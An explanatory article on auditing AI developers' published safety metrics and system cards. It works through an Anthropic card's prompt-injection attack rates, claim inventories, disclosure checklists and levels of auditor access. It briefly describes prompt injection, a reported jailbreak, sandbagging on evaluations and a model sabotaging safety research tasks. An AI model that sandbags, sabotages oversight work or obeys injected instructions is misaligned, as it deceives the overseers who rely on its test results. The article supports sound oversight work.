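# Auditing the accuracy and understandability of published AI safety metrics and model cards

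## What developers publish about safety, and what an audit of it checks

Companies that develop AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, and they publish many of the results. Most of these results are safety metrics, numbers offered as evidence about such abilities and behaviour or about the strength of a model's defences. A typical metric is the share of harmful requests that a model refused. Regulators, business customers and journalists rely on these numbers because few of them can run the tests themselves. An auditor checks what a developer has published against the records behind it, much as a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against its ledgers.

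### Cards, reports and dashboards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model card, a record of one or two pages to accompany each trained model. The team, most of whom worked at Google, had in mind systems that classify faces or text. Commercial face-analysis software was already in use when researchers found that it made far more errors on some groups, including darker-skinned women. The proposed card therefore gives results separately for each group and for combinations of groups. Its nine sections include model details, intended use, test data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. The intended readers included engineers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use a card to seek a remedy.

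In practice, engineers came to write model cards for other engineers. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, adopted the format. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards for models on the platform with 43 requirements drawn mostly from guidelines on AI ethics. All ten cards described the data and the results, but none described security measures against outside threats, even though earlier studies had singled out five of them as good examples.

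The format also fits today's general-purpose models badly. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on the reporting of evaluations and pointed out that the 2018 template has no dedicated place for safety tests and does not require each score to be tied to its benchmark, prompts and metric. They then filled in their own form for a version of OLMo 2, an open language model. The form's safety section has a single score, 80.6, with "N.A" in the metric field.

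A system card covers the model and whatever surrounds it in use. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026), an essay from the AI Research Center, cites OpenAI's card for GPT-5, a product that combined a fast model, a reasoning model, smaller fallback models and a router that chose between them. Developers use the label loosely, so an auditor has to read each card to find out what its developer counted as the system.

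The main example here is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which is dated 9 June and is more than 300 pages long. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model release. It also publishes a separate series of risk reports, each covering all of its models at the time of writing. In each report, the company assesses the overall level of risk based on the models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards in place. A customer choosing a model will mostly want the system card, while the risk report matters more to someone deciding whether the company is keeping its models under control.

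Developers write all of these documents about their own products, while dashboards mostly come from outsiders. A dashboard is a public page that collects scores for many models, changes as new ones arrive, and lets people compare models across companies. Developers use dashboards too. Anthropic took most of its figures for rival models from those rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards, and ran only some of the tests itself. An error on a leaderboard can therefore end up in a system card, and dashboard figures do not always match developers' own.

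### One set of weights, two configurations

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Fable 5 is for general use and comes with classifiers, programs that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model or build a competing one. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the app sends it to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners.

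A score for Fable 5 can therefore reflect the work of two models. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) of 89 coding tasks. Mythos 5 scored 88% on it and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's runs, a safety refusal was triggered and Opus 4.8, which scores 82.7% on its own, took over for the rest of the run. On straightforward harmful requests, by contrast, the two configurations gave harmless responses at nearly the same rate, 97.09% and 96.94%.

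Anthropic chose which configuration to test in each section and labeled the choice. For the chapter on agents, meaning models that act through tools such as a browser, it tested only Mythos 5, on the grounds that Fable's classifiers would obscure how the model itself behaves. That is sensible, but it leaves readers who care about the public product to work out whether the findings apply to it, which an auditor can check.

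### What goes into one number

One test in that chapter covers prompt injection during web browsing. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, hoping the agent will obey it as if it came from the user. The table gives the attack success rate, here the share of attempts that worked, for three models with extended thinking on. The numbers in brackets show how many of the 129 scenarios had at least one successful attempt.

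| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards in use at publication | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% (71) | 6.5% (25) | 0% (0) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% (19) | 2.0% (8) | 0% (0) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81) | 0.5% (5) | 0.08% (1) |

The 29.7% figure applies to a particular snapshot, a version of the model saved at one point in training. Anthropic tested the final snapshots except where it notes otherwise, so the figure should describe the released weights. The expert red-teaming on biological weapons in the same card generally used an earlier snapshot without the usual training to refuse. Anthropic expected the final model to have similar abilities but did not compare the two directly.

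Safeguards make the largest difference. Mythos 5 does slightly better than Opus 4.8 without safeguards, but thirteen times worse with those in use when the model card came out. The 0% figure is for protections that Anthropic was still planning to deploy at that time, so 6.5% is closest to what a customer would have experienced in June.

The test items here are 129 environments with attacks by professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it. The company replaces the attacks when its models get too good at resisting them, so rates from this card and an older one may be based on different attacks, even under the same heading.

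The harness is the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and limits during a test. Its effect is clearest on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81% when the leaderboard's maintainer ran it, 83% when Anthropic ran it in the same harness, and 83.4% in OpenAI's own harness. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, so which model ranks higher depends on which GPT-5.5 run is used. Settings also affect results. In the browser test, turning off extended thinking lowered the unprotected rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 17.8%.

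A grader also has to decide whether an attack worked. In the browser test, the grader is a program inside the test environment. In another test in the card, on malicious coding requests, the grader is an AI model, and Anthropic warns that changing it from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 may have slightly shifted the results.

The graded attempts can be summarized by attempt or by scenario. Attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts, and at least once in 71 of 129 scenarios (55%). An attacker with time for ten tries would care more about the 55%. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In the card's coding test, safeguards lowered the success rate from 0.45% to 0.41% of attempts, but the number of breached scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Anthropic found that this rise was within the range of chance.

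Anthropic defines the rate in the browser figure in two ways. In the text, it is the share of injections the model actually viewed that succeeded, but in the caption it is the share of all attempts. Ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios make 1,290, and three of the smallest rates in the full table (0.08%, 0.39% and 1.16%) match 1, 5 and 15 successes out of 1,290. This suggests that either the caption is correct or the models saw nearly every injection. Only the records could show which.

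Finally, the card gives no margin of error for the browser test, though it does for other results. The 97.09% above has a margin of ±0.20 percentage points. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mythos 5 responded appropriately in 54% of cases (±14 points), compared with 70% (±13 points) for Mythos Preview. Without these margins, a reader would be more confident of a decline than the data justify.

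### Four questions that people run together

A critic who calls a safety report misleading may mean that a number is wrong, that something is missing, that a metric measures the wrong thing, or that readers will misunderstand the report. Each complaint needs different evidence. A published statement is accurate if it matches the underlying records. A report is complete if it includes the results and conditions that would change a reader's mind. A metric has construct validity if it measures the property in its label. Understandability depends on what the intended readers conclude, which an auditor cannot learn by checking records.

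A card with a correct 4.8% attack success rate from one test, and no mention of 29.7% from another, would be accurate and incomplete.

Both figures appear in the full Fable and Mythos card. The 4.8% comes from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan and is the chance that an attacker succeeds within a hundred tries. In the executive summary, Anthropic highlights the Gray Swan result as the best yet on that benchmark and mentions the coding and computer-use tests, but leaves out the browser test. The full card therefore passes on completeness here, but a reader who stops at page four gets a more favorable picture. The benchmark's construct validity is also in question, because Gray Swan drew its attacks from a pool of known ones. About a page after the result, the card warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". The 4.8% may be a good measure of resistance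 to known attacks but a weak measure of resistance to an attacker who adapts.

A published metric can be accurate without being a valid measure. The clearest example is a test of how much a model can speed up a piece of AI training code. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported a speedup of 16.53 times, but the company's own analysis had produced 22.33. This looks like a copying error, since 16.53 is also the published figure for Claude Opus 4.5. Correcting it would have made the card accurate, but 22.33 was still not a good measure, because the test had been running on several types of processor and the score depended partly on which one a run used. On fixed hardware, the same model reached 35.52.

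### Auditing the report is not testing the model

An auditor checks whether a developer's safety report is accurate, which doesn't require attacking the model. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked Fable 5's cyber safeguards and within a few hours found a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) that worked on single questions. Before release, its staff did not manage to get the model to complete long tasks reliably. An auditor checks whether Anthropic reported these findings faithfully, and whether they fit the statement in its summary that breaking these safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The quality of the report doesn't show how dangerous the model is. Auditors sometimes re-run a test to see whether they get the published number.

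Anthropic tried something close to an audit on its own text. It gave Claude Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the chapter on alignment (roughly, whether the model has acceptable aims and behaves accordingly) and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. That was the right question for an audit, but the reviewer was not independent, since Anthropic developed it. Anthropic published the model's assessment that the draft was fair, and added that the tone of the assessment was perhaps slightly warmer than the model's own list of concerns warranted.

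### The order of the work

The steps below are in this order because each builds on earlier ones. For example, recalculating a rate is useful only once the auditor knows what it counts.

1. The auditor chooses the claims on which decisions rest and looks at whether the developer has disclosed enough to test them. A safety score with no stated metric fails here.
2. Next comes access to the records and staff behind those claims, which can expose a claim that has no surviving record, or a developer who shows only the flattering ones.
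3. Checking definitions catches a rate with two denominators, like the one in the browser test.
4. Checking the data catches faulty test questions, wrong grades and runs on a snapshot other than the one named.
5. Recalculation catches misprints, wrong averages and missing or mistaken margins of error.
6. Reconciliation, which means explaining difference by difference why two published figures for the same thing disagree, catches comparisons between models that ran under unlike conditions.
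7. Tests with real readers catch correct statements that people misread, for instance by taking the 0% for the protection they already have.
8. Testing the conclusion catches the case in which every number is right and the overall judgement, such as "risk is low", still does not follow from them.
9. Finally the auditor writes a verdict and asks for corrections, and the developer's reply may catch the auditor's own mistakes. Anthropic issued a round of corrections to the Fable and Mythos card two days after publication; in three sections, the figures had carried the name of the wrong configuration.

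## Selecting the claims and checking that enough is disclosed to test them

A 300-page system card contains more claims than an auditor can check, so the auditor starts by listing them in a claim inventory and deciding which to pursue. To build the inventory, the auditor splits the document into statements that could each be true or false on their own, and records where each one appears and what evidence the developer cites for it. The auditor then checks whether the developer has published enough information for anyone to test the claims that matter most.

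### Making the inventory

Most sentences in an executive summary contain more than one claim. Auditors can split a sentence wherever one part could be false while the rest is true. Words such as "both", "across" and "including" usually show where to split.

*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) treats anything that leads readers to judge a risk acceptable, even a table or scorecard, as a safety claim. It sorts claims into nine types, which auditors can use to decide what evidence to look for. For a claim that a model can't do something dangerous, the auditor needs to know how hard the testers tried to get it to. For a claim that a safeguard makes a risk acceptable, the auditor needs evidence that the safeguard works against that particular risk.

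Each claim gets a row with five entries: exactly where it appears, the claim in plain words, the evidence the developer cites, any words that need defining, and what would change if the claim were false. Stanford HAI's guide for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI*, has three questions that work well on each row. What exactly is the developer claiming? What did the developer test? What is the evidence that the test supports the claim?

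The last entry in the row determines the order in which the auditor checks the claims. Claims that support a release decision or a stated level of risk come first. Comparisons with rivals' models come next, because customers use them to choose products. A claim should also move up if nobody outside the company could find an error in it, such as a result on a private benchmark, which outsiders can't rerun as they could a public one.

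### A worked example

Anthropic has since published a card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the successors to the two models in the June card. Its opening summary has two sentences on alignment risk, followed immediately by three on cyber evaluations. Together they contain eleven claims.

| Place | Claim | Evidence cited | Needs defining | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, sentence 1 | The risk of catastrophic harm is low, where it used to be very low | August 2026 Risk Report | "Low" | The stated risk level is wrong |
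| Alignment, sentence 2 | The change reflects uncertainty after recent incidents in cyber evaluations | August 2026 Risk Report | Which incidents | Something else raised the risk level |
| Cyber, sentence 1 | Each of the two models has the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any Anthropic release (two claims) | None directly | "Overall" | An earlier model is the one to worry about most |
| Cyber, sentence 2 | Each does at least as well as Mythos 5 (two claims) | Internal test suite | On every test, or on average? | The new models are weaker than stated |
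| Cyber, sentence 3 | Mythos 5.1 does substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all cyber tests in the card | Results in the card | "Substantially", and the exceptions | Partners lose a reason to prefer it |
| Cyber, sentence 3 | It does so on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym (four claims) | Results in the card | The margin on each | As above |

The alignment claims rank highest because Anthropic has changed a stated level of risk. The evidence for the change is in a separate risk report, which the auditor also has to read.

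Ranking claims by what happens if they are false works poorly for the second cyber sentence. "Meet or exceed" would be true whether Mythos 5.1 scored the same as Mythos 5 or twice as high, but if it scored twice as high, a reader would want to know whether safeguards built for the older model are still enough. The auditor should therefore add the question "by how much?" to the row. Another question is whether Fable 5.1 has cyber classifiers like its predecessor's, because if it does, the claim about its capabilities presumably describes the model with them switched off.

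The four claims about named tests rank lowest, but an auditor can check them in minutes if the card gives scores for both models. They are worth checking early because a mistake in an easy claim suggests that the harder ones may also be wrong. None of the eleven claims compares Anthropic with a rival. The June card's line calling the Gray Swan result the best yet on that benchmark would go in the inventory as such a comparison.

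An inventory drawn only from the summary will miss unfavorable results reported in later chapters. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the June card by the Norwegian research institute Simula, points to UK AI Security Institute tests in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than earlier versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic reported the result, but in Simula's view it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The auditor should read the chapters for results that conflict with the summary and give each one a row in the inventory too.

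### How many published claims can be checked

Many claims fail this check. In *From Claims to Compliance*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same benchmarks. Mahule rated 38.1% well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated and the rest in between. Safety claims were rated worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

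Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% around the 38.1%. Treating all 412 claims as independent gives almost the same interval (33.4% to 42.8%). But the claims came from 92 documents, about four or five from each, and a developer who supports one claim properly probably supports the next one too. If Mahule resampled claims rather than whole documents, as the match suggests, the true uncertainty is larger. The interval also leaves out disagreement over the ratings. Before relying on the percentages, an auditor would want to know how Mahule picked the documents and how often two raters put the same claim in the same class.

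The figures don't transfer well to the largest developers' system cards. Many Hugging Face cards contain no safety claims. Of the roughly 98,000 models in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), only 9,555 (9.76%) had an entry for safety risk assessment. HELM reports come from an outside group with no product to defend. A 300-page system card can hold far more evidence, but that evidence is also more likely to come from private tests on models that outsiders can't run.

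In *From Claim to Check*, another ICML paper, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators and checked whether a reader could validate each one using only the information released with it. About 13 claims (21%) passed the six-field rubric. Chaudhury presents the work as a proof of concept, and with so few claims the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. The 21% isn't directly comparable with Mahule's 38.1%, because the two rubrics test different things. A claim can be well supported in a document and still be impossible for a reader to reproduce.

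Simula found the same obstacle in the June card. Outsiders can't reproduce several of its strongest benchmark results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, its proprietary methods, very large amounts of computing power or settings that ordinary customers can't select. When Simula published, Anthropic had also shut both models down because of a US export-control order, so for a time outsiders couldn't rerun even the simple tests. Simula saw similar practices in cards from OpenAI and Google, and rated Anthropic as more open than either about comparisons with other models and about contamination (test questions appearing in the training data). However, Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

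### STREAM, a checklist for chemical and biological tests

To judge disclosure consistently, an auditor needs a fixed list of what a report should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides one for reports on benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six categories. The team built on a checklist that one member had used to read such reports, and took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

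| Category | Criteria | What the report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat in question, the scores that would rule the danger in or out, a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and format of questions, how the testers made the grading criteria, who or what graded, how far graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Exact model version, safeguards active during the test, how the testers drew out the model's best performance |
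| Model performance | 3 | Average or maximum scores, uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores for comparison, or a reason for leaving them out and another point of comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion on risk, what would have overturned it, a forecast, the time allowed for interpretation, any disagreements |

A report scores 0 on a criterion if it misses the minimum standard, 0.5 if it meets only the minimum and 1 if it meets the higher standard for full credit. For example, the criterion on ruling a danger in or out requires the developer, at minimum, to state whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has, or lacks, the capability. For full credit, the developer must also give the score ranges, briefly justify them and state whether it set them before or after running the test.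 In McCaslin and colleagues' model answer, science undergraduates score 60%, so a model that scores lower almost certainly lacks the capability, while one that scores higher needs more testing. An auditor can hold a developer to a threshold like that, especially if the developer set it before running the test.

Developers get credit only for what their own report includes. If the original paper on a benchmark gives human scores but the developer's report leaves them out, those scores don't count. Developers may withhold hazardous details without losing points, provided they share them with an independent body and the report includes that body's statement about them. No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only when people graded the test and others only when a model did.

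To help independent scorers reach similar results, McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two recent reports using a near-final draft of the standard, then clarified its wording. They also expected to revise the standard as testing methods improve, so an auditor should record which version was used. The scores that follow use version 1.

### Three developers' reports against STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied version 1 of the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before the standard existed, so the scores describe their usual reporting practices rather than compliance with the standard.

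The team took the best example of each criterion from any of the three reports and found that 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met, including eight that were fully met. None of the reports even partly met the other seven. The total is probably 23 because some of the 28 criteria are alternatives to each other, and only 23 apply to a test with one kind of grader and a human baseline.

Individual tests scored much lower than this composite. For o3, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. These counts don't distinguish partial from full credit, so they can't be converted into STREAM points.

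The team names five items on which the reports can be compared directly. The two middle rows concern the Virology Capabilities Test. The biosecurity group SecureBio developed this test, and all three companies used it in some form.

| Item | o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample question from the test | No | No | No |
| Confidence intervals, virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human scores, virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
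| Sufficient detail on elicitation | No | No | No |
| Concrete conditions that would overturn the conclusion | No | No | No |

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Without human scores, readers could see progress but couldn't judge the level the model had reached. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model outscored them on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is flawed because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

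That difference between versions also affected o3's results. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio recommends a format in which the model must identify every correct answer. When it later tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so an auditor shouldn't treat this as concealment. But when two models score the same, an auditor should check whether the test was too easy to show a difference between them.

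Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but showed none of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required factual recall or planning. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the dangerous parts blacked out, which would show the difficulty without revealing the rest of the test.

All three members of the team had helped write STREAM. For most tests, two of them scored independently, and then all three settled disagreements together, with a majority vote in a few cases. Only one person made the first pass on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team invited each company to object before finalizing the scores, and still warns that reasonable people could score some items differently. The paper also makes a small numbering error, sometimes labeling the criterion on sample questions 1.i or 1.ii instead of 1.iii, its number in STREAM.

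Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed of their time, so the results may make the industry's reporting in spring 2025 look better than it was. The results don't show how good a 2026 card is, so an auditor has to score it afresh, and can reuse many of the criteria for other risks. For example, the June card's browser test does well on the number of scenarios, the safeguards and the grader, but badly on uncertainty. A reader can recompute the share of scenarios breached from the card alone, but needs the run records to recompute the share of successful attempts.

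### What other instruments require

Dhar and colleagues proposed EvalCards, a short form that is quicker to fill in than STREAM and covers any general-purpose model. It has a field for each score's metric and a separate section for outside risk assessments. Blank fields help an auditor see what is missing. On the form for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, six of the eleven capability scores have no stated metric, and the sections on safety and outside assessments are empty. The form has much less room than STREAM to explain how testers graded answers or what a score implies about risk. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is a separate project with a similar name that combines results from many sources.

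Government bodies have mostly written for the people who run tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published by the US standards agency NIST on 30 January 2026, announced a draft guide called *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). The voluntary guide covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST took comments on this initial public draft until 31 March.

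*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft, and in July it still linked to the initial version. The network includes nine countries and the European Union and was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Under its guidance, evaluators should write down what they want to measure before they start, check automatic grading against human judgement on a sample, and record each change to the prompts or scoring, with the reason and the effect. An auditor will later want to see those records. But the guidance leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't cover much of what a system card reports about safety.

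*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion post from Canada's industry department (ISED), applies to evaluations of every kind. ISED says evaluators should at least state the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflict of interest. STREAM has no criterion for conflicts of interest. In ISED's example of why uncertainty matters, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better.

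The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers started, grades companies on how much they disclose about their models, including training data and computing power. It is useful for comparing companies' general openness, but an auditor can't tell from a company's total score whether a particular safety figure can be checked.

### What a disclosure score leaves out

All of these instruments measure disclosure, and a fully documented figure can still be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet their standard, STREAM, even if its tests are badly flawed. One example of a wrong figure is Anthropic's misprinted speedup for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even if the card had described the test, the hardware and the number of runs in full, the number would still have been wrong, and no criterion in STREAM would have caught the error.

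*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes three gaps in disclosure rules for training data: the required disclosures may not serve the stated goal, the rules may go unenforced, and the published information may change neither what developers do nor what the public understands. Disclosures about safety tests could fail in the same ways if developers learned to write them just to satisfy the checklist.

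Samadi gives each claim two separate results. The first is a score out of 100 for how well a document supports the claim. The second is a label of high, medium or low confidence in the evidence, which depends on how much of the method is public and whether outsiders have challenged or repeated the work. A carefully written claim that rests on secret tests can therefore score well but be labelled low confidence.

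Outsiders can't check a figure if the developer doesn't disclose how it was measured. Reed and colleagues needed to know the question format, which OpenAI had named, to explain why o3 and o1 both scored 59% on virology. Without that detail, the matching scores would have looked like evidence of no progress. A low disclosure score means that readers have to take the developer's word for a figure, not that the figure is wrong.

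An auditor's response to a failed claim depends on why it failed. Chaudhury found three main causes: ambiguous wording, an incomplete account of the test procedure, and no access to the setting in which the test ran. A developer can often fix ambiguous wording in one sentence, so the auditor should ask for that straight away. To resolve the other two, the auditor needs to see the company's records and talk to the people who ran the tests.

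## Obtaining access and staying independent

The company under audit holds most of the records the auditor needs and can usually refuse to share them. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years, pointed out in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts. The auditor therefore has to negotiate for access, and the terms determine which errors they can find and whether readers have reason to believe a clean result.

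### Four levels of access

| What the auditor can use | Checks this permits | Checks this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The published document only | Whether figures agree with each other, whether rates fit the stated counts, whether text and captions define a metric the same way | Whether any figure matches the records, or whether the developer left out a bad result |
| The model, through its public interface | Rerunning public benchmarks on the product that customers get | Tests on unreleased snapshots, on private questions or without safeguards; how the developer graded its own runs |
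| Transcripts and grading records | Recounting successes, regrading answers, recomputing rates and margins of error | Whether the set of transcripts is complete, and why the developer dropped a run or chose a setting |
| Staff, code and internal logs | Which runs took place, on which snapshot and hardware, and how each number got from the analysis into the report | Concealment by people who control the logs |

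Anyone with Anthropic's June card can work out that three of the browser test's rates fit 1,290 attempts, but an auditor needs the transcripts to learn what Anthropic counted. Checking the misprinted speedup for Claude Sonnet 4.6 required the fourth level, because the correct figure was in the company's internal analysis and an auditor could tell which processor each run had used only from the run logs.

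Public access to a model is of limited use to an auditor. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a released product's safeguards can hide the model's capabilities. Request limits can also leave an evaluator with too few runs for a reliable result. And a customer who reruns a test on Fable 5 may get some answers from Opus 4.8.

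Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for outside evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access includes all of the internals and the ability to retrain the model. Evaluators also get more information about the model at each level, from minimal to comprehensive.

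An auditor checking a published number seldom needs the model's weights, because errors such as a misprint or a wrong denominator appear in the paperwork. Information and time matter more. Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access, and found that evaluators have had anywhere from no time before a model's release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

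One exception is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, warned that its setup for testing OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". METR also had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that METR could not have detected deliberate underperformance without seeing the model's internal reasoning. A sandbagged score can match every record and still badly understate what the model can do, so an auditor who suspects sandbagging needs deeper access to the model in addition to the files.

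### How much assurance the access can buy

Brundage now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The paper gives its cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length and cost | Typical access | What auditors can detect | What can escape them |
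|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box use of several model versions, some internal documents | Glaring gaps between policies and documents, dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice, any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of test logs, interviews across departments | Cherry-picked test results, sloppy safety work | Problems in areas they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
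| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access, all relevant staff, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring or hardware, collusion |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several separate teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware itself | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

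For someone checking a system card, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An auditor at AAL-1 takes most of the company's statements on trust, while one at AAL-2 reruns a sample of the company's tests and can catch it if it published only flattering results.

Brundage and colleagues recommend at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI and want the most advanced companies to aim for AAL-2 soon. In January they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, but they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

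These levels describe confidence in how a whole company manages risk, which is a much broader question than whether one table is accurate. An auditor with every transcript from the browser test could determine its attack success rate almost beyond doubt and still know nothing about the company's other models. Attaching an AAL to that finding would be misleading. The auditor should state, for each claim, what access supported the check.

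### Pressure on the auditor

The audited company pays for most audits. A contract can ensure that the fee doesn't depend on the findings, but Brundage and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because the auditor may still hope for future work or continued access. They cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. AI auditors would struggle to stay below that limit because there are so few frontier developers to work for.

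One alternative is a shared fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pool their money, and that their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, convene its founding members to make the first contributions. This would make auditors less reliant on any one client, but the industry would still be paying them, so their independence would still depend heavily on who chose them.

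Donations also create conflicts of interest. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of leading AI companies and some from the AI Underwriting Company. Two people from that company are among the co-authors of the AVERI paper, which argues that insurers would benefit from audits. An auditor should disclose ties like these, although they don't make the proposal wrong.

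A company could bias an audit by choosing which claims the auditor checks or which transcripts to hand over. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a related complaint by Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". The auditor should therefore choose claims from their own inventory, draw the sample themselves, and keep the right to widen the scope if something looks wrong.

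A company needs to see a draft of the audit report before publication to correct factual errors and identify trade secrets. If it can also delay the report indefinitely, it can hold back unfavorable findings until after the model's release, when they matter less. A fixed deadline for comments largely prevents this, and publishing the company's objections alongside the auditor's answers lets readers judge the disputes.

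Auditors who report bad news may lose the client, or face a lawsuit if the findings hurt the company's share price. Most auditors have far less money than the companies they would be fighting. Researchers without a contract risk having their accounts suspended, because terms of service meant to stop misuse can also prohibit honest safety testing. Brundage and colleagues suggest safe harbors, which are legal protections for people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Without waiting for a law, companies could promise not to retaliate. Standard contracts would also help by keeping companies from shopping around for an auditor who accepts weaker terms.

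Some companies will refuse access to particular records. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when the company gives no adequate reason for refusing, as financial auditors do. At least, the auditor should name the withheld records in the report. Otherwise readers will assume that the auditor saw them.

### AEF-1 and how SecureBio applies it

In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test AI models, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Evaluators must disclose who they are, what they covered, what limits they faced on access and publication, and any conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Their payment can't depend on the results, and they choose their own methods. They also need "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being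 evaluated". Charnock and colleagues object that neither AEF-1 nor the EU's code of practice makes clear when each kind of access is necessary.

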